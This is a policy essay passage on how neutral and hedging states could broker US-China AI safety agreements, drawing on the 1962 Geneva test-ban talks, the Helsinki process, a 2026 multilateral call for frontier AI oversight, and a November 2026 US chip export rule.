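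### If nobody knows whether AI favours attack or defence

An AI system that finds flaws in software can help an intruder break in or help the owner repair the flaws first. Whether intruders or owners benefit more may depend on the target, since a large technology company can update its software much faster than a small hospital. For countries, the balance between attack and defense also depends on whether AI could ever defeat a nuclear deterrent, which Fearon doubts.

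Christensen and Snyder's theory depends on what governments believe about attack and defence, so it gives no clear prediction if they have no firm belief. In their theory, governments tend to form these beliefs from their last major war, and armed forces that civilians do not control tend to favour attack. There has been no major war between countries with advanced AI, so officials may rely on looser comparisons, such as the nuclear arms race or recent cyberattacks. Companies also have a motive to tell officials that AI will be decisive and arrive soon, because such claims attract investment and government contracts.

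If the two leading powers were self-sufficient, the theory would expect them to avoid both errors despite uncertainty about attack and defence. But the United States depends on Taiwan, so that uncertainty matters more.

Allies may also reach different conclusions. Japan is close to Taiwan and might think it had to act at once in a war, while the Netherlands could wait, as Britain did behind the Channel. Disagreement between opponents can be worse. In the 1880s Germany thought each of its rivals was too well defended to conquer and left them alone. In the late 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union thought attack was harder than Hitler did, so he could defeat countries one at a time while the others waited.

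A government may make both errors at once, because it may expect some dangers to arrive quickly and others slowly. An American president who believed that a year's delay would lose the AI race might commit the country to fight for Taiwan. The same president might leave safety research to companies and allied governments, believing that losing control of AI was a distant problem that somebody else would solve in time.

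## What do neutral and hedging states add, and what is lost when they join a bloc?

Allies can pull a bloc leader into danger or leave it to pay for safety work. But the United States and China also deal with many states that are not firmly on either side. Neutral states, such as Switzerland, stay out of military alliances as a settled policy. Hedging states maintain working ties with both blocs and avoid committing to either. If all of these states joined one bloc or the other, the two rivals could lose help that their own allies are badly placed to give.

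A third state can give rivals a place to meet. It can draft a proposal that neither could accept from the other, or check that both are keeping an agreement when neither would admit the other's inspectors. It can also publicly argue for restraint.

An experiment from the 1980s suggests why an outsider's draft might help. The psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in San Francisco about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Of those told it came from President Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told it came from Mikhail Gorbachev. Diplomats read proposals more closely than pedestrians do, but they also have to defend them at home.

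### The eight in Geneva

In March 1962 the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament began work in Geneva. Each alliance had five seats, although France never took its seat. The other eight members were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself.

American, British and Soviet talks on banning nuclear tests had broken down in January over inspection. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union said this would be spying.

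On 16 April the eight non-aligned members proposed in a joint memorandum to build a monitoring system from the seismic stations that countries already ran. A commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would study the data. If the commission could not explain a tremor, the country where it happened would have to supply more information and could invite the scientists to visit.

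The memorandum did not make clear whether a country could refuse to invite inspectors. The Soviet Union took visits to be voluntary, while the United States thought they had to be compulsory for the system to be effective. Both accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation, largely because each could read it in its own way. The ambiguity kept the talks going through a year in which both superpowers were testing bombs, but it only postponed the disagreement.

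Both sides then moved closer. In August the United States and Britain offered a complete ban that relied on nationally run stations, as the eight had suggested, instead of internationally staffed posts on Soviet soil. The eight deserve only part of the credit, because new American research on detecting explosions had also given Washington a reason to make the offer. In December Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand to seven, and neither side went further.

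In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished a treaty in less than two weeks, without the eight neutral states. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, so they no longer needed inspectors or a scientific commission. The superpowers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

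A shared scientific system took much longer to achieve. In 1976, at Sweden's proposal, governments set up a group of experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 then provided for a worldwide network of stations and a data centre in Vienna. The network is running, although the treaty has never come into force.

The eight had more success with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the same committee discussed later in the decade. The superpowers agreed between themselves on the wording of the ban on transferring nuclear weapons, but pressure from non-aligned members led them to add a promise to negotiate on disarmament. The committee also gave the American and Soviet delegations a place to work out the 1963 hotline agreement.

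Public appeals had less effect. In October 1961 the UN General Assembly asked the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

### The neutrals at Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, gave states outside the two blocs more influence. It had 35 members and worked by consensus, so Switzerland had the same formal veto as the Soviet Union. Moscow wanted a conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders. In 1969 Finland offered to host it, and Western governments found it easier to accept an invitation from Helsinki than from Moscow.

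The neutral and non-aligned states, among them Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, worked as a loose group. Their diplomats often ran the informal meetings where delegates drafted the text. By mid-1974 the talks were stuck on Western demands for freer movement of people and information. The Soviet Union wanted that part of the text to protect each state's right to apply its own laws. Western governments thought this protection would let the Soviet Union ignore everything else.

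In July the neutrals proposed a way round this. The general principles would mention each state's right to decide its own laws, next to its duty to respect international law, and the section on people and information would refer back to those principles. The Soviet Union got the wording it wanted, and the West kept it out of the section where it would have done the most damage.

Neutral states also wanted notice of military exercises, partly because they had no allies to warn them. Under the Final Act, governments agreed to give 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. This was voluntary, and less than the neutrals had asked for.

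The neutral states had little part in the hardest questions. Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worked out the wording on peaceful changes to borders, which mattered most to West Germany. The two alliances discussed cuts in their armies in separate talks in Vienna, without the neutrals. Those talks ran from 1973 to 1989 and ended without a treaty, so excluding the neutrals did not guarantee a result.

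The neutrals were perhaps most useful after 1975. A follow-up meeting in Madrid nearly collapsed after Poland imposed martial law in December 1981. A draft by the neutral and non-aligned states became the basis of the document that governments adopted in 1983. That document led to a conference in Stockholm, where in 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military activities on its territory.

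In both Geneva and Helsinki, outsiders helped most when the rivals wanted an agreement but could not settle its wording. The outsiders could not persuade a superpower to reveal something it wanted to hide. Washington and Beijing have not defined the "incidents" that their new AI channel is for, and a third state could help them write a definition. It would be much harder for a third state to get either of them to open its data centres to inspection.

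### A call from 20 countries

On 21 September 2026, governments outside the two leading AI powers made their own proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland and Norway led the effort. The 22 first signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

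The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

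The United States and China did not sign the Call, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Other leaders can still sign. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

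The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian comment article, contrasts the Call with the private dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on a few days later. It argues that a channel between two capitals neither verifies what either one does nor includes anyone else. The Call probably did not lead to that channel, since The Jakarta Post reported that American and Chinese officials had already discussed it on 20 September.

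The eight in Geneva sat on a committee with both superpowers and addressed a dispute that the superpowers were already trying to settle. The 2026 signatories lack that advantage. They have no seat in the US-China dialogue, and the Call contains no compromise between known American and Chinese positions. So far, it is closer to a public appeal than to the 1962 memorandum.

Some critics think even a successful agreement would come too late. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws and hold developers liable. Governments could do this while negotiating, but EU and US enforcement would not bind Chinese developers working only in China.

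### States with ties to both camps

Many of the countries behind the Call have already joined the American grouping, Pax Silica, or the Chinese one, WAICO. Eight of the 20 were on The National's June list of Pax Silica members, and three helped to found WAICO. Kazakhstan is in both. The table shows the states that matter most here, and a "yes" in the third column marks first signatories only.

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | September Call | Added by the November chip rule |
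|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Accounts differ |
| India | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | No | Yes |

The WAICO column comes mainly from Supercar Blondie's list of the 29 founders. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) also names Qatar and Egypt as founders, which would put Qatar in both groupings. Their inclusion is probably a mistake, because Supercar Blondie's longer list matches AsiaOne's regional totals without them.

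Kazakhstan is the clearest example of a hedging state. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, told The Astana Times that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and the chance to shape international rules. The government has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia. According to KBC (2026), President Tokayev praised China's leadership at WAICO's founding in July and said it could become a leading institution for the future of AI. Two months later he signed a call for UN members to consider creating another AI institution.

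India has kept more distance from the Call and from WAICO. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, according to NDTV. An article in The Tribune suggests that India stayed out of WAICO because it and China distrust each other, and kept away from the Call to preserve its options. The article urges India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two leading powers do it alone. Neutral states did this kind of drafting well at Helsinki, but India could do it only if both powers wanted its help.

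### The chip rule of 16 November

The US Commerce Department made hedging harder with a rule released on 16 November and in force three days later. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will end up in places such as China, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

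According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule still lets companies headquartered in the United States receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the required monthly reports name the buyers, the users and the number of chips. For everyone else, officials decide case by case, considering American security, how well the country controls its own exports, and how closely it works with the bureau on enforcement.

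A second part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Frontier developers train on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more. Chinese companies can still rent enough for small projects abroad, but not enough for a frontier training run. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

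The rule names members of both groupings. Singapore was a founder of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported, but the rule named it the next day. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia helped found WAICO.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also adds a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals between approved companies. The other two summaries do not mention this. The law firm also says that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one form of approval, although Israel was another founder of Pax Silica.

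Joining the American grouping did not give a country unrestricted access to American chips. Washington seems to judge each country by how likely chips sent there are to reach China. That gives hedging states less reason to choose a side, but a strong reason to help American officials enforce export controls.

### The case against hedgers

American officials had grounds for concern. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after Washington restricted sales to China, and that local data centres then rented the computing power to Chinese companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed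 denies diverting any to China.

Many companies thought that renting out chips, unlike smuggling them, was legal. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade such rentals, which National Law Review expects will surprise many of them. Whether or not the rentals were legal, they helped Chinese developers stay closer to the frontier. A smaller gap leaves less room for safety work but also gives the side that is behind less reason to attack, so a hedging state that sells to both sides may increase one danger while reducing the other.

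Hedgers can also play the rivals against each other. Egypt did this before it sat on the Geneva committee. In 1955 it bought Soviet-bloc arms through Czechoslovakia while negotiating with the United States and Britain for money for the Aswan High Dam. When the United States and Britain withdrew their offer in July 1956, President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, which set off that autumn's crisis. The superpowers can also exploit quarrels among other states, as Wayman warned.

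In AI, a hedging state could ask each side for chips, models or data centres on easier terms than the other offers. The Tribune recommends that India use the competition between Washington and Beijing as leverage. Both powers might benefit if that leverage gets India a say in safety rules, but probably not if it gets India a powerful model with fewer safeguards.

A small state can cause as much trouble by using a veto as by bargaining. In July 1975 Malta held up the Helsinki agreement until the other 34 states accepted its wording on security in the Mediterranean. The delay was short, but a small state with a veto over an urgent AI agreement could do more harm.

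Hedging states may not know enough to help. Sweden had seismologists who could judge whether a tremor was a bomb, but most of the other seven had much less to contribute. Few governments today have staff who can test a frontier model, and companies decide how much outsiders may see. The Call's request for wider access to expertise and evaluation suggests that its signatories know this.

Even experts need the trust of both sides. The 1953 armistice in Korea set up a commission of four supposedly neutral countries to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. In 1956 the American-led command ended the commission's inspections in the South, complaining that the North was evading them. A panel with one country friendly to Washington and one friendly to Beijing could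 easily divide in the same way.

### Does joining a coalition end a state's usefulness?

Membership in a bloc seems to matter less than what a state does. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland stayed outside NATO but adopted the European Union's sanctions. When it offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, Russia refused, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. Turkey belonged to NATO and had sold Ukraine armed drones, but it did not join the sanctions. In July 2022, Turkey and the United Nations brokered a deal to let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea. Turkish, Russian, Ukrainian and UN inspectors checked the ships together until Russia left the deal a year later.

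Turkey also controls the straits the ships had to use, so Russia had little choice but to deal with it. Still, the comparison suggests that a state can lose more trust by enforcing one side's economic restrictions than by belonging to that side's alliance.

A country can host talks without being neutral. In 2025 American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Three of those cities are in NATO countries, including Sweden, which had joined only the year before. In 2026 the two governments held most of their AI talks in each other's countries.

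Members of a coalition can still argue for restraint. Norway and Finland were on the June list of Pax Silica members when they launched the Call. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed it, then the San Francisco Declaration in November. Estonia had endorsed the American statement against strict AI regulation in June, and in September it signed a demand for mandatory testing. Arguing for restraint may have been easier because the founding declaration that Singapore signed in 2025 was non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. But Japan, South Korea, Britain and India are in Pax Silica and did not sign the Call. Membership may have discouraged some of them, although France did not sign either, and it was not on the June list in its own name.

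When a neutral state joins a bloc, the greatest loss could be its usefulness as a verifier. The San Francisco text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce members' policies on sensitive technology. Under the November rule, suppliers must also get information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. Beijing would have reason to fear that a Singaporean inspector would tell Washington what he saw in a Chinese data centre. VOA reported that Beijing already objects to closed groupings in AI, even though the State Department says Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country.

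The same records could be useful if both powers ever agreed to limits. A data centre in Malaysia that records which companies use its chips, and how many, has much of the information an inspector would need. For China to accept the records, they would have to go to a body it trusted as well, and the United States would have to report on its own companies, but the present rule includes neither condition.

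The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can rely less on neutral countries because it sends parts of the same sample to at least two approved laboratories, so no single country decides the result. It has approved laboratories in the United States, China, Russia and Singapore, among others. American and Chinese institutes could test an AI model in parallel in the same way. But a chemist needs only a small sample, while an evaluator needs access to the model itself, which neither government is likely to give its rival. A third country that both trusted could run the tests on its own premises, which would make it more useful for AI than it is for chemical weapons.
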